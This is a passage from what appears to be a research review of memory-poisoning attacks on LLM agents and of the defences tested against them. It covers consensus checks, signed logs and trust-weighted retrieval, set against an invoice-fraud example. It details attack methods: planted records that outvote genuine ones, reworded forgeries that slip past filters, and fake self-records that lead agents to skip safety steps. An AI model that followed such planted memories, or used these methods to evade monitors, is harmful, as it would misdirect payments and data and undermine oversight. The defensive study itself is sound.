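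The zero attack success rates for origin labels are weaker evidence than they appear, because the benchmark gave the monitor correct labels, and the rule blocks these attacks by design when the labels are correct. A test with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, is better evidence of how the monitor works in practice. The attack succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without the monitor and in none with it, because the monitor kept its labels outside the text that Mem0 rewrote.

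In another test, a language model scored memories for maliciousness and blocked those above a threshold, but it made errors because the laundered records looked like ordinary ones. At the strictest setting that still let some legitimate actions through, it missed 3.7% of the laundered attacks and blocked two thirds of the legitimate actions. At the strictest setting that blocked no legitimate actions, it missed 25.9% of the attacks.

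This guarantee protects the agent's actions but not its beliefs. When the agent asks for authorisation to pay B, the user may find five matching notes as convincing as the agent did. The rule can also prevent the agent from acting on a true belief. If the supplier really has moved, the agent can go on paying A, because A came from trusted sources.

Louck also tested what happens when trusted principals are compromised and vouch for the attacker's value. With a threshold of two, no attacks succeeded with one compromised principal, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. Raising the threshold to three stopped those attacks as well. These results match the f + 1 count. Two compromised principals under the same administrator also succeeded 67% of the time when the monitor counted them separately, but never when it counted them as one.

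However, the two-principal threshold applies only when an untrusted record supports the payee. If an attacker takes over the registry and makes it return B, the monitor labels B as trusted, finds no untrusted support and allows the payment. Sending a note in support of B would hurt the attacker, because it would trigger the threshold. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk. A company could reduce this risk by requiring two principals for every change of payee, whatever the source.

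### Reading through opaque references

*PerMIT*, from October 2026, also restricts what the agent can read. It uses two language models: a protected agent that plans the work and calls the tools but never sees unapproved outside text, and a quarantined reader that can search that text but can't use any tools. When the reader finds an account number in the March notes, the protected agent receives only an opaque reference to it, which it can pass to the payment tool without seeing the number.

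Before the payment tool runs, a gate shows the user the exact account number, where it came from and which tool will receive it. If the user approves, the system creates a confirmed copy that the agent can read and reuse with that tool. The original stays untrusted, and so does any summary the reader writes. An empty search returns the same kind of reference as a successful one, so an attacker can't signal to the agent by changing how many records the reader finds.

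The system trusts only what the user types and what someone approves at the gate. It therefore treats a registry lookup as untrusted, like an email, which is stricter than Louck's rule. In January the user would have had to type account A or approve it once for payments. After that the agent could pay A without asking, but a payment to B would need approval at the gate.

*PerMIT* proves two theorems about this interface. One, Action Integrity, states that every value reaching a sensitive tool is exactly one that the user typed or approved for that tool, no later than the call. The proof assumes that labels depend only on the source, that nobody can alter stored records, that the gate displays exactly what the tool will receive, and that users who approve a value intend that tool to use it.

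Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They start with the same approved memories and have the same typed inputs, random choices and schedule, but their untrusted text can differ in any way. Let DT(ρ) be everything the gate displays during a run, together with the user's decisions, and let Beh(ρ) be the protected agent's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

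The proof compares the two runs step by step. As long as the displays and decisions match, the agent receives the same information in both runs, so it makes the same next move. Planted text can therefore influence the agent only by changing something the system displays and logs. The theorem doesn't cover influence through timing, such as how long a search takes.

The proof assistant Lean checked both theorems for a single user and for runs of any length, so they don't depend on a small model as T3 does. Some features are proved only on paper, including the full treatment of batches of values and the whole system for sharing memories. The proofs are about a specification of the interface, so a company would have to make sure its software follows the specification.

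Neither theorem guarantees that the agent's beliefs are true. Reasoning Integrity keeps hidden text from shaping the agent's reasoning, which neither SMSR nor Louck's monitor attempts. But if the user approves B, both theorems still hold and the thief gets paid. The approval has no expiry date and isn't tied to one invoice, so the agent can pay B again next month. The agent can also combine separately approved values, and the combination may be harmful even if each value looked harmless.

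The effect of a compromised channel depends on which channel it is. A hijacked registry does less damage than under Louck's rule because its reply still has to pass the gate. However, a user who checks B against that registry will probably approve it. An attacker who can type as the user bypasses the gate. If someone tampers with the gate so that it shows A and sends B, the assumptions of both theorems fail.

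*PerMIT* reports tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email lies dormant in memory until the user raises a sensitive topic. No attack succeeded against any of the four main agents tested when language models made the gate's decisions. But only 0–10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate approved everything, so most failed for other reasons, and the result is weak evidence of how well the models judged. The models also rejected 8–32% of legitimate requests.

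### Sharing approvals in a community

Asking each user to approve every value is slow, so *PerMIT* lets a community share approvals. Once N different members have approved the same text for the same tool, everyone can use that text with that tool without further approval. A single rejection normally freezes this process and sends the text to a panel of up to k members. The process resumes if m of them accept the text. Each member's approval counts only once for a given text, and a scheme for certifying identities has to prevent Sybil attacks.

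Suppose the attacker controls f members, of whom g can sit on panels, and each honest member rejects the planted text with probability at least q. The chance that the community ends up trusting the text is at most

(1 − q)^(N − f) + P(at least m − g of k − g honest panellists accept it)

where each honest panellist accepts with probability 1 − q. The first term covers the case in which no honest member objects before the text has enough approvals. The other covers a panel that wrongly clears it. With N = 10, f = 2, g = 1, k = 31, m = 20 and q = 0.6, the terms are about 0.07% and 0.83%, which gives a limit of 0.896%. Asking for more approvals would barely help, because N doesn't affect the panel.

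The limit is very sensitive to q, rising from about 10% at q = 0.5 to about 90% at q = 0.3. A coherent cluster can lower q for every honest member at once, because they all see the same convincing story. The theorem allows for this by defining q as the rejection rate of the most easily fooled members the attacker can reach, given everything that has happened so far. This definition makes the proof sound but q very hard to measure, since an average over past decisions could be far too high. *PerMIT* acknowledges that the community offers no guarantee against false content that honest members can't recognise.

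The limit also applies to each attempt separately, and a reworded text counts as a new attempt. For a hundred versions at 0.896% each, the combined limit is about 90%. Caps on how much each member can submit slow this down but don't prevent it. If the attacker takes over more members' accounts, f rises, and once it reaches N the formula gives no protection.

In five billion simulated attempts, the attacker's success rate stayed below the limit, but the researchers had chosen the rates at which simulated members rejected planted texts. In a live test, communities of up to 90 language-model agents adopted none of 12 planted texts. With so few attempts, the true adoption rate could still be as high as 22%. The texts were also direct memory injections, which may be easier to spot than a supplier's plausible new account number.

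## Experiments on checks that compare memories with one another

None of these proofs supports judging memories by how well they agree. Researchers have still built several systems that do this, and some stopped most of the attacks in their designers' own tests. Their success depended heavily on how many of the compared records were genuine.

### One reasoning path for each memory

A planted record may look harmless until the right request comes along. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, cite a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories, and they conclude that inspecting records one at a time is unreliable. Their system instead works out what the agent would do with each record alone and compares the results:

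1. The agent retrieves the K memories closest to the current request.
2. For each memory, the model explains what it would do given the request and that memory. It then reduces the explanation to a chain of things and relations, called a reasoning path ρᵢ.
3. A scoring function S gives each path a divergence score, sᵢ = S(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρ_K}), which measures how far the path departs from the group.
4. The agent discards every memory whose score exceeds a threshold τ and plans its action from the rest.
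5. The system saves each rejected path as a "lesson" in a separate store. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one of them.

Suppose the agent retrieves the January invoice, the registry lookup, a record of an earlier payment to A and one of the March notes. Three paths end in a payment to A and one in a payment to B, so the check discards the note.

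The main version of A-MemGuard uses a language model as a judge in place of the score and the threshold. The judge reads all K paths, writes a "consensus plan", and decides whether each path is consistent with that plan. Wei and colleagues also tried two numerical versions on a medical task. One measured each path's distance from the average path, and the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time at every threshold. The other looked for paths that belonged to no cluster. Its strictest setting cut attack success to 19%, but the agent then handled only 42% of ordinary requests correctly.

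The lessons are meant to stop an agent from treating its past mistakes as precedents. The summary of *A-MemGuard* that the machine-learning conference ICML published in 2026 describes the defence as growing stronger over time. That improvement depends on the check rejecting the right paths. If the March notes outnumber the genuine records, the path that leads to A becomes a lesson, and the agent will reconsider a later plan to pay A.

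### Results at retrieval and at the end of the task

Wei and colleagues tested two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, each with two retrieval methods, DPR and REALM. The agents answered general-knowledge questions in one task and queried medical records in the other. The attack, AgentPoison, plants records that the agent retrieves when a request contains a certain trigger. The table gives the attack success rate without and with A-MemGuard at each of two stages.

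| Task | Model and retrieval method | At retrieval | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2% | 100% → 36% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 100% → 2% | 100% → 36% |
| Medical records | GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2% | 100% → 13% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6% |
| Questions | GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 20% → 2% | 36% → 23% |
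| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 38% → 0% | 48% → 43% |
| Questions | GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 25% → 6% | 28% → 18% |
| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | 32% → 18% | 54% → 34% |

Wei and colleagues' headline claim is that attack success fell by over 95%, which matches the retrieval figures for the medical task. Measured end to end, attack success fell by 64–94% in the medical task and 11–36% in the question task.

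The attack may not have caused all of the remaining end-to-end successes. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so an agent that makes an ordinary mistake can also give the answer the attacker wanted. Llama with DPR answered only 52% of ordinary questions correctly with no attack. In the medical task, the undefended Llama agent with REALM adopted the attacker's reasoning in 9% of trials, yet the attack counted as successful end to end in every trial.

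A-MemGuard did better than three alternatives: a language model that edits suspicious content out of memories, a trained classifier, and a filter for unusual text. In the medical task, end-to-end attack success was between 72% and 100% with the alternatives. Against an attacker who can only send ordinary queries and rely on the agent to save them, A-MemGuard cut average attack success from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

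With GPT-4o-mini and DPR, A-MemGuard lowered accuracy on ordinary medical requests from 83% to 71% but raised it on questions from 63% to 77%. It also increased the medical agent's token use from about 3,600 to about 7,800.

Wei and colleagues explain these results by saying that planted records lead to different reasoning from genuine ones. In a separate collection of agent interactions, they found that less than 1% of the extracted relations appeared in both harmless and malicious interactions. But relations that name particular people, files and accounts may rarely recur even between two batches of genuine records, so the figure is hard to interpret without measuring that overlap too. It is also weak evidence about an adversary who copies the form of genuine records.

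### The records that reach the comparison

A-MemGuard's threat model assumes that the memory is "mainly composed of benign records" and that only a small fraction are malicious. This is reasonable for a whole store, but it may not hold for the records that the check compares, which are only those the agent retrieves for their similarity to the current request.

Suppose five of the store's 10,000 records (0.05%) are the planted March notes. Four records drawn at random would include a planted note only about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose the agent asks which account to pay and retrieves only records about that account, each equally likely to be selected. The table shows how often the planted notes then outnumber the genuine records among those retrieved.

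| Genuine records about the account | Records retrieved | Planted majority | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 20 | 8 | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The other 9,975 or more records make no difference. With two genuine records about the account, the check can at best reach a tie, and retrieving more records worsens the result. With twenty, the check usually works, and retrieving more records helps. But an adversary who can send unlimited notes can outnumber twenty records too. Twenty genuine records for A would also outvote an honest supplier's first notice that it has moved to B.

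Wei and colleagues' own test fits the favourable case. With Llama and DPR in the medical task, attack success fell steadily as the agent retrieved more memories:

| Memories retrieved | Attack success, end to end | Accuracy on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 47% |
| 4 | 36% | 64% |
| 6 | 28% | 65% |
| 8 | 4% | 66% |

They attribute the improvement to a stronger consensus. The trend is clear, but the last figure, 4%, is imprecise. Nearly all their medical percentages correspond to whole-number counts out of 47, so the 4% probably represents two successful attacks.

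Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) say in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that A-MemGuard's method doesn't apply to memories of plain facts, because these offer no comparable reasoning paths. That may be too strong, since a model can reason from "the account is A" to a payment. But when a fact appears in only one record, such as the accomplice's telephone number in a single note, no reasoning path from another memory can contradict it.

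### How genuine memories weaken an attack

Genuine memories can protect an agent even without a consensus check. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied an attacker who tries to make a medical agent return one patient's data when asked about another. When the memory began empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When it began with six genuine records, only two of them about the patient being asked about, the rates were 7% and 0%.

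With GPT-4o-mini, the main reason seems to be that the agent retrieved only three records, ranked by textual similarity, and the genuine ones about that patient often ranked above the planted ones. With Llama, the planted instructions got through almost every time, but the agent followed the pattern of the correct examples.

Sunil and colleagues then let the agent retrieve more records, and attack success rose again. With three, five and ten records retrieved, the attack succeeded 6%, 20% and 38% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, and 0%, 13% and 27% of the time against Llama. In these tests the attacker planted four records alongside the six genuine ones, so an agent retrieving ten records read most or all of the store.

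This is the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found, probably because the planted records ranked differently. AgentPoison's records come near the top of the results when the trigger is present, so retrieving more brings in genuine ones. In Wei and colleagues' study, the genuine records came first, and retrieving more brought in planted ones. A designer can't choose a safe number of records to retrieve without knowing which situation applies. Wei and colleagues' agent also had a filter to remove outliers, while the agent in these tests used whatever it retrieved.

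Sunil and colleagues expect attacks on real medical systems to be much harder, because those systems may hold millions of records. The extra records will help only where many of them concern the same patient and the same kind of question. The researchers tested only one pair of patients and one question.

### Planted entries as the consensus

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, tested an attack called FARMA, which is designed to create a majority of planted entries. These entries imitate the agent's own records of past decisions and indicate that a required safety step has already taken place. Further entries cite the earlier ones as precedent. FARMA assumes an attacker who can write to the memory repeatedly and label the entries as the agent's own work.

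The researchers ran each task twice, once with an empty memory and once with the planted entries. They counted a success only if the agent acted safely the first time and skipped the safety step the second time. Each figure in the table comes from 50 trials.

| Task and model | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Medical records, GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% |
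| Medical records, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 38% | 0% |

SENTINEL is the researchers' own defence. In the medical task, A-MemGuard made no difference, whether it used a language model as the judge or a set of fixed rules, which takes less compute. The planted entries agreed with one another, so none of them stood out.

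In the other two tasks, the agent could see competing evidence when it decided. The question-answering agent had two retrieved passages and the shopping agent had three product listings. This evidence seems to have helped much more than A-MemGuard did, because the attack failed about half the time even with no defence. With A-MemGuard, the attack success rates were 46% and 38%, a little lower than without it, but with 50 trials the differences could be due to chance. In the supplier case, the equivalent evidence would be a fresh registry lookup that the agent sees as it prepares the payment.

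The medical experiment is a hard test for any consensus check because the agent's memory probably held few genuine records. Each attack planted 13 entries among the agent's reasoning records, and the run without an attack used an empty memory. The result shows that A-MemGuard fails when its assumption about the retrieved records is false, but leaves open how the system would do with twenty genuine records on the same point.

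Doyle's truth maintenance program rejects circular support, but it would still accept these entries if it treated everything in the agent's decision log as a premise, which is close to what the agents did here.

A check could compare the agent's answer with the one the model gives from its training alone, rather than comparing memories with one another. Sharma tested a rule of this kind in the style of A-MemGuard. With one planted entry, the attack succeeded in only 3.8% of 450 trials. But the questions were about the policies of a fictional company, which the model couldn't know, so the check always flagged the malicious answer and the agent fell back on answering without memory. The rule would also flag correct answers that the model couldn't know from training, such as a supplier's account number.

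### SENTINEL and rewording

SENTINEL passes entries through five filters. The first four check for suspicious words and patterns and for untrusted sources. When Karamchandani and colleagues removed the fifth, the Reasoning Guard, the success rate of the FARMA attack in the medical task rose from 0% to 100%, while removing any one of the other filters had no effect.

The Reasoning Guard calculates five signals between 0 and 1 and rejects an entry if their average is above 0.5. Four concern the entry itself: whether its source suits its content, how many stock phrases it contains, whether it claims an implausibly perfect record, and how it is laid out. Only the fifth is a consistency check. If an entry cites a number of earlier cases, the program counts the matching entries in the store and flags the entry if there are too few.

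SENTINEL rejected none of 326 genuine reasoning records, so it probably wrongly rejects less than about 1% of similar records. But the researchers built its list of suspicious phrases by analysing FARMA's own templates, so their main test measured how well SENTINEL recognised the text it was designed to recognise. They reported that it gave no significant protection in a preliminary test against an attacker who knew the phrases and paraphrased the entries.

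Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, measured this failure with their own reproduction of the Reasoning Guard. Reworded entries succeeded in 295 of 300 trials against GPT-4o without a defense and in all 300 with SENTINEL. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 294 and 297, and for Llama 3.1 8B they were 133 with and without SENTINEL. The attack didn't take unusual skill, because when Rahman and Kim had a language model do the rewording, its first batch included successful entries for each model.

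They also found that SENTINEL blocked a third of legitimate operations in their main tests and half in a smaller test with a commonly used agent framework. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the zero errors on 326 records, because SENTINEL's error rate depends on how an agent writes. In the main tests, the agent's genuine notes came in three styles, and SENTINEL rejected those worded like an audit log. It will therefore wrongly reject more notes from an agent that keeps careful logs.

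Rahman and Kim also tested an anomaly detector as a stand-in for A-MemGuard and similar systems. It compares the words in an entry with those in the agent's ordinary notes. Reworded entries still succeeded 85% of the time with both GPT models. Genuine notes had familiarity scores between 0.111 and 0.286, and planted entries between 0.100 and 0.294, so no threshold could separate them. A detector that compares meaning might do better, but a forger can imitate meaning too. Rahman and Kim's own defence checks a protected log of what the agent did instead of the entry's wording.

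### Checking a claim before storing it

The MemPoison benchmark includes a simpler check, which compares a new claim with trusted records when the agent is about to save it. Gao and colleagues assembled 1,227 cases and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents retrieved three records for each request. For a new claim x and a trusted record m, the check calculates a risk

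r(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

where a measures how many words the two share, s measures whether they give different addresses or similar details, and u measures whether x uses the language of an update. The check rejects x if its risk against any trusted record is above 0.58. The table shows attack success averaged over the ten models.

| Attack | Undefended | With the check |
|---|---|---|
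| One openly false record | 45% | 5% |
| Several records that are harmful together | 52% | 23% |
| A record that stays dormant until a later request | 77% | 28% |

The check was very effective against single false records, and the reduction for the other attacks was also substantial. But the benchmark makes the check's task easier by storing the genuine background records first and without checking, so there are always true records to compare against. In the supplier case, this is like knowing that the January records are genuine.

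The formula also shows why attacks in several parts get through. A record with no conflicting details or update language has s = 0 and u = 0, so its risk is at most 0.45 and the check always admits it. Gao and colleagues found that across their write-time defences, the agent stored the parts but failed to retrieve all of them in 39% of the multi-part cases. When it did retrieve them all, the attack succeeded 84% of the time. Ranking records by how trustworthy their source is did slightly better than the consistency check against multi-part attacks, with 17% attack success, but it did little against the other two kinds of attack.

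An honest supplier's notice of new bank details would score the same as a forged one with the same words. The main results don't measure how often this matters. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 94.4% to 93.7%, but those tasks used only the background records, which the check admits automatically. In a separate test where the agent needed a legitimate update, Gao and colleagues tried a rule that rejects every new record. Attack success was 3.7%, and accuracy was 2.2%. The consistency check's 5% attack success against single records is close to the 3.7% from rejecting every new record.

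### Parts that combine and copies that agree

The planted records in MemPoison and FARMA work in different ways, which Gao and colleagues' method for measuring influence makes precise. Let Δᵢ be the change in the agent's response when record i is missing from what it retrieves, and let Δᵢⱼ be the change when both i and j are missing. Their interaction is

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose a harmful response counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. If the harm requires both records, removing either one prevents it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each record is enough alone, only removing both prevents the harm, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Gao and colleagues measured an average interaction of 0.18 on their scale in the multi-record cases, as one would expect when records combine to cause harm.

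The five March notes are closer to the other kind. Each supports B, so a company that deletes one will see no change in the agent's behaviour and may conclude that the note was harmless. A test that removes records one at a time will miss such a cluster. MemPoison's multi-record attacks use records that work only in combination, so its results don't show how the write-time check would handle many copies that agree.

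### Treating agreement as a warning

A check can also treat similarities among records as a sign of poisoning. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) looks for planted records that arrive together. It defines an attack as coordinated when at least two of the four retrieved records are planted, regardless of how many planted records are in the store. A quick test counts how many of the four arrived close together, how many share a writer, and how many come from the same context, such as one session, without considering what the records say. If this test finds nothing, a language model examines each record.

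On four models, the combined system caught 99% of the attacks and also flagged about 10% of the harmless sets. The language model alone caught 38% of the attacks. Detection improved with the number of planted records, from 73% with two to 93% with three and 100% with four or more. A consensus check does worse as the share of planted records grows, so the two methods could complement each other.

An attacker can also avoid these signals. Detection fell to 73% when the planted records came from different writers and to 87% when they were spread over time. Detection fell to 47% when the attacker avoided all three signals. Avoiding the signals may take more effort than rewording does, particularly if the attacker controls only one account. But the system depends on accurate labels, and in FARMA the attacker could also write the labels.

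In the supplier case, the test would flag the March notes because they came through one mailbox in one month. It would also flag five genuine notes from a supplier that had moved. A flag is therefore a good reason to call the supplier, but not to delete the notes.

### Older and newer models

Most of the evidence on A-MemGuard, FARMA and SENTINEL comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, all from 2024, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to the agents of late 2026. A stronger judge might detect that a set of entries contains no evidence of real work, but a stronger agent might also understand a subtle false claim better and act on it.

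Rahman and Kim saw signs that more capable models are easier to fool. Without a defence, their reworded entries fooled both GPT models 98% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 44% of the time, apparently because the small model often failed to infer that the safety step was done. Three models from two families are only weak evidence of a trend. The ten undefended models in MemPoison show no clear pattern, though the newer ones were at least not safer. The attack success rate was 67% for GPT-5, 55% for GPT-4o and 61% for Llama 3.1 8B.

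The one test of A-MemGuard on a more recent model is in *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which ran the official code with GPT-5.4 mini and four retrieved records. A-MemGuard flagged 72–81% of planted records and 41–48% of genuine ones. At these rates, if one of the four retrieved records is planted, most of the flagged records will be genuine. Removing genuine records especially harms a consensus check, because it depends on them for its majority.

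In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and found them broadly susceptible to memory poisoning. All the defences they tried, including an adapted version of A-MemGuard, gave only partial protection.

Some of their attacks used no false records. In one kind, the harmless and harmful versions of the memory kept the same number of genuine experiences from the same pool, but selected different ones. In another, the agent processed identical experiences in a different order. Both could change what the agent later did. In the supplier example, an adversary might arrange for the agent to keep only the lookups in which the registry was months out of date. The records would all be true and consistent with one another, so a consistency check would have nothing to reject, but the agent would learn to distrust the one source that could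 expose the March notes.

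## Experiments on checks that use evidence outside the memory text

If an agent's memory keeps only the lookups in which the registry was out of date, those records don't show that others are missing. A complete log of lookups would, provided the adversary can't edit it. In 2026, several researchers tested defences that use this kind of evidence, such as a log of the agent's actions, the channel each record came through, or the time and writer of each record.

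### A log of the agent's own actions

The FARMA attack from Karamchandani and colleagues plants notes that the agent has already carried out a safety step. Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM), which Rahman and Kim proposed in August 2026, checks whether the step really took place:

1. Trusted code carries out the agent's actions. When it runs a safety step, such as validating the source of a medical record, it adds an event to a log that no other program can validly write to.
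2. Each event contains an action aᵢ, its subject xᵢ, a step number sᵢ and a tag mᵢ. The trusted code computes the tag with a secret key k, as mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁). Here ‖ joins the items together, and HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly compute without the key.
3. When the agent proposes to skip a safety step for some subject, a program verifies all the tags and looks for a matching event. If it finds one in an intact log, it allows the skip. Otherwise it runs the step.

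Each tag depends on the one before it, so altering an event or removing one from the middle breaks the chain. If an intruder deleted the latest events, the shorter chain would still pass, but the agent would only repeat some steps.

The program ignores the wording of the planted note, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker. Van Cleve argued that agreement among witnesses counts only if they really testified. PoEM applies a similar condition to an agent's notes about its own work.

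### Why signatures failed

Rahman and Kim compared five defences with an undefended agent in three tasks: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. They ran 180 trials per model with obviously suspicious forgeries and 300 with reworded ones. The last column shows how often the agent could skip a step it really had carried out before.

| Defence | Attack success, open forgeries | Reworded, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Reworded, Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips kept |
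|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99–100% | 44% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL | 0% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Anomaly detector | 78% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures | 100% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always run the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

Signatures failed because the system signed the attacker's entries, the same problem described earlier for SMSR's tags. In these tests the attacker controlled a component with permission to write to memory, such as a hijacked plugin. Rahman and Kim did not test the random sampling that SMSR adds for such cases.

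PoEM also relies on a secret key, but the trusted code uses it only when a safety step runs. An attacker can therefore get a valid event for a source only by getting the agent to validate that source, which runs the safety step. The zeros in the table follow from this design, so they mainly show that the program worked as intended.

The comparison understates the value of always running the step. That rule scores zero in the last column because the agent never skipped a check, but the agent could still finish its work. Always running the step is the better policy when the step is quick, such as a registry lookup before a large payment. PoEM is more useful when the step takes a lot of time or effort, such as a long test or a question to a busy user.

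Rahman and Kim also attacked PoEM directly in three ways. They wrote a false event into the log without the key, relied on a genuine event for a different subject, and planted a note that the source was exempt from validation. PoEM blocked all three attacks. A simpler version that checked neither the tags nor the subject failed to block the first two, so both checks are necessary. With 1,000 events in the log, each check took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for one call to the language model.

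### What the log cannot confirm

PoEM protects only the decisions that engineers have connected to it. If a company requires a logged confirmation before a payment but not before a change to its address book, the March notes could still lead the agent to replace the supplier's telephone number with the accomplice's.

An event also stays valid indefinitely unless someone adds an expiry rule. The agent did look up the supplier in January, so without such a rule the log would let it skip the April lookup.

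The more basic limit is that the log covers only the agent's own actions, so no event in it can show whether the supplier moved to account B, as the March notes claim. The log can help only if the company requires some action, such as confirming a new payee, before the agent pays.

Even then, the company has to define the events carefully. In the published design, an event records the action and its subject but not the result. If the subject is just "the supplier", a lookup that returned account A would let the agent skip the check before paying account B. The company could avoid this by making the subject "the supplier and account B" and logging only successful confirmations. But if the agent calls the accomplice's number and is told that B is correct, it will log a confirmation that did take place, even though the claim is false.

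### False statements with nothing to detect

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company, against false claims about the world. The questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark whose answers are hidden in long chat histories. Each question had its own store of about 250 exchanges between a user and an assistant.

For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a false answer and wrote three short exchanges that contained it. In one case the user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. The planted exchanges contained no instructions, and Karunanidhi did not optimise them against the search system, though they reused the question's key words. The 360 planted exchanges made up about 1.2% of the corpus and cut accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%.

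Aegis screens each new memory for malformed input, passwords and other sensitive data, and known injection phrases, and it can also ask a language model to classify the text. It refused none of the 360 planted memories, although with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier it caught 83% of a set of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The version without a language model caught 62% of the injections, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. Karunanidhi's abstract pairs that lower false alarm rate with the 83% caught by the version that uses Haiku.

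Karunanidhi argues that better screening of the text wouldn't solve the problem, because the only thing wrong with the planted exchanges was that they were false. This is a practical example of the two-worlds argument described earlier.

The agent read 15 memories for each question, and 20% of them were planted. That is three per question, so all three planted memories must have reached the agent essentially every time. As with A-MemGuard, the planted records' small share of the whole store gave little protection.

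The agent usually retrieved genuine evidence as well. In a closely related test, it did so for 99% of the questions but answered only 31.7% correctly. It saw this evidence alongside three false memories that agreed with one another, so the main problem there was not that the planted memories had displaced the evidence.

### How much weight to give the channel

Aegis also labels each memory with a level of trust based on its channel and uses the label to rank search results. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of a memory is

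score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question, and trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels. A trusted memory therefore starts with an advantage of 0.7wₜ. An untrusted memory can overtake it only if its lead in similarity is greater than

0.7wₜ / wₛ

The product shipped with wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. The planted memories were worded like the questions and led the genuine evidence by 0.32, so they ranked above it. Karunanidhi then tried wₜ = 0.35 and wₛ = 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544, enough to keep the planted memories from ranking above the genuine evidence.

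Tests on two further corpora measured how the larger weight affects honest material from untrusted channels. In the first, about 19% of the memories were harmless, came from untrusted channels and contained none of the answers. The second had no planted memories, but the memories that contained the answers came through untrusted channels.

| Corpus | Weight on trust | Accuracy | Planted memory ranked first |
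|---|---|---|---|
| No planted memories | – | 85.0% | – |
| Planted memories | 0 | 30.0% | 100% |
| Planted memories | 0.15 | 31.7% | 87% |
| Planted memories | 0.35 | 47.5% | 2% |
| Planted memories and harmless untrusted ones | 0 | 31.7% | 100% |
| Planted memories and harmless untrusted ones | 0.35 | 70.0% | 0% |
| Nothing planted, but answers came from untrusted channels | 0 | 85.8% | – |
| Nothing planted, but answers came from untrusted channels | 0.35 | 4.2% | – |

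The shipped setting had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.80). The larger weight helped against planted memories, but it reduced accuracy to 0.0417, or five correct answers out of 120, when the evidence came from outside. In that test, the agent never retrieved a memory containing the answer, and 96% of the time it replied that it didn't know rather than inventing an answer.

For example, suppose an honest email has a similarity of 0.80 to a question about the supplier's account. With the larger weight, every trusted memory with a similarity above 0.80 − 0.544 = 0.256 ranks higher than the email. An agent that reads only the 15 highest-ranked memories will miss the email if 15 trusted memories are above 0.256, even if none of them contains the answer.

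The 70.0% in the table is inflated for the same reason. None of the harmless outside memories in that corpus was useful, so removing them all also removed distractions. A company that needs no information from outsiders could expect a similar benefit, but few companies are like that.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because any weight that offsets the attacker's lead would also hide honest outside evidence: trusted memories on related subjects are seldom much less similar to the question than that evidence. This is plausible for a store full of related conversations, but Karunanidhi tested only two settings. A margin just above 0.32 would put the honest email behind trusted memories with a similarity above 0.48. Whether the store holds 15 such memories depends on its contents and on how the search system measures similarity.

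The larger weight may even penalize honest outsiders more than attackers. In the first corpus, planted memories kept 8.8% of the places, or about 1.3 of the 15 per question. Honest untrusted memories kept none in the other two corpora. The corpora differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the effect is plausible, because an attacker can word a note to match the expected question and an honest supplier writing a letter would not.

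The penalty also lets an adversary hide genuine records from the agent by making them arrive through an untrusted channel. Karunanidhi estimates that the loss would be proportional, so an agent that gets a tenth of its evidence from untrusted channels would lose about a tenth of its answers.

### Reserving places for outside memories

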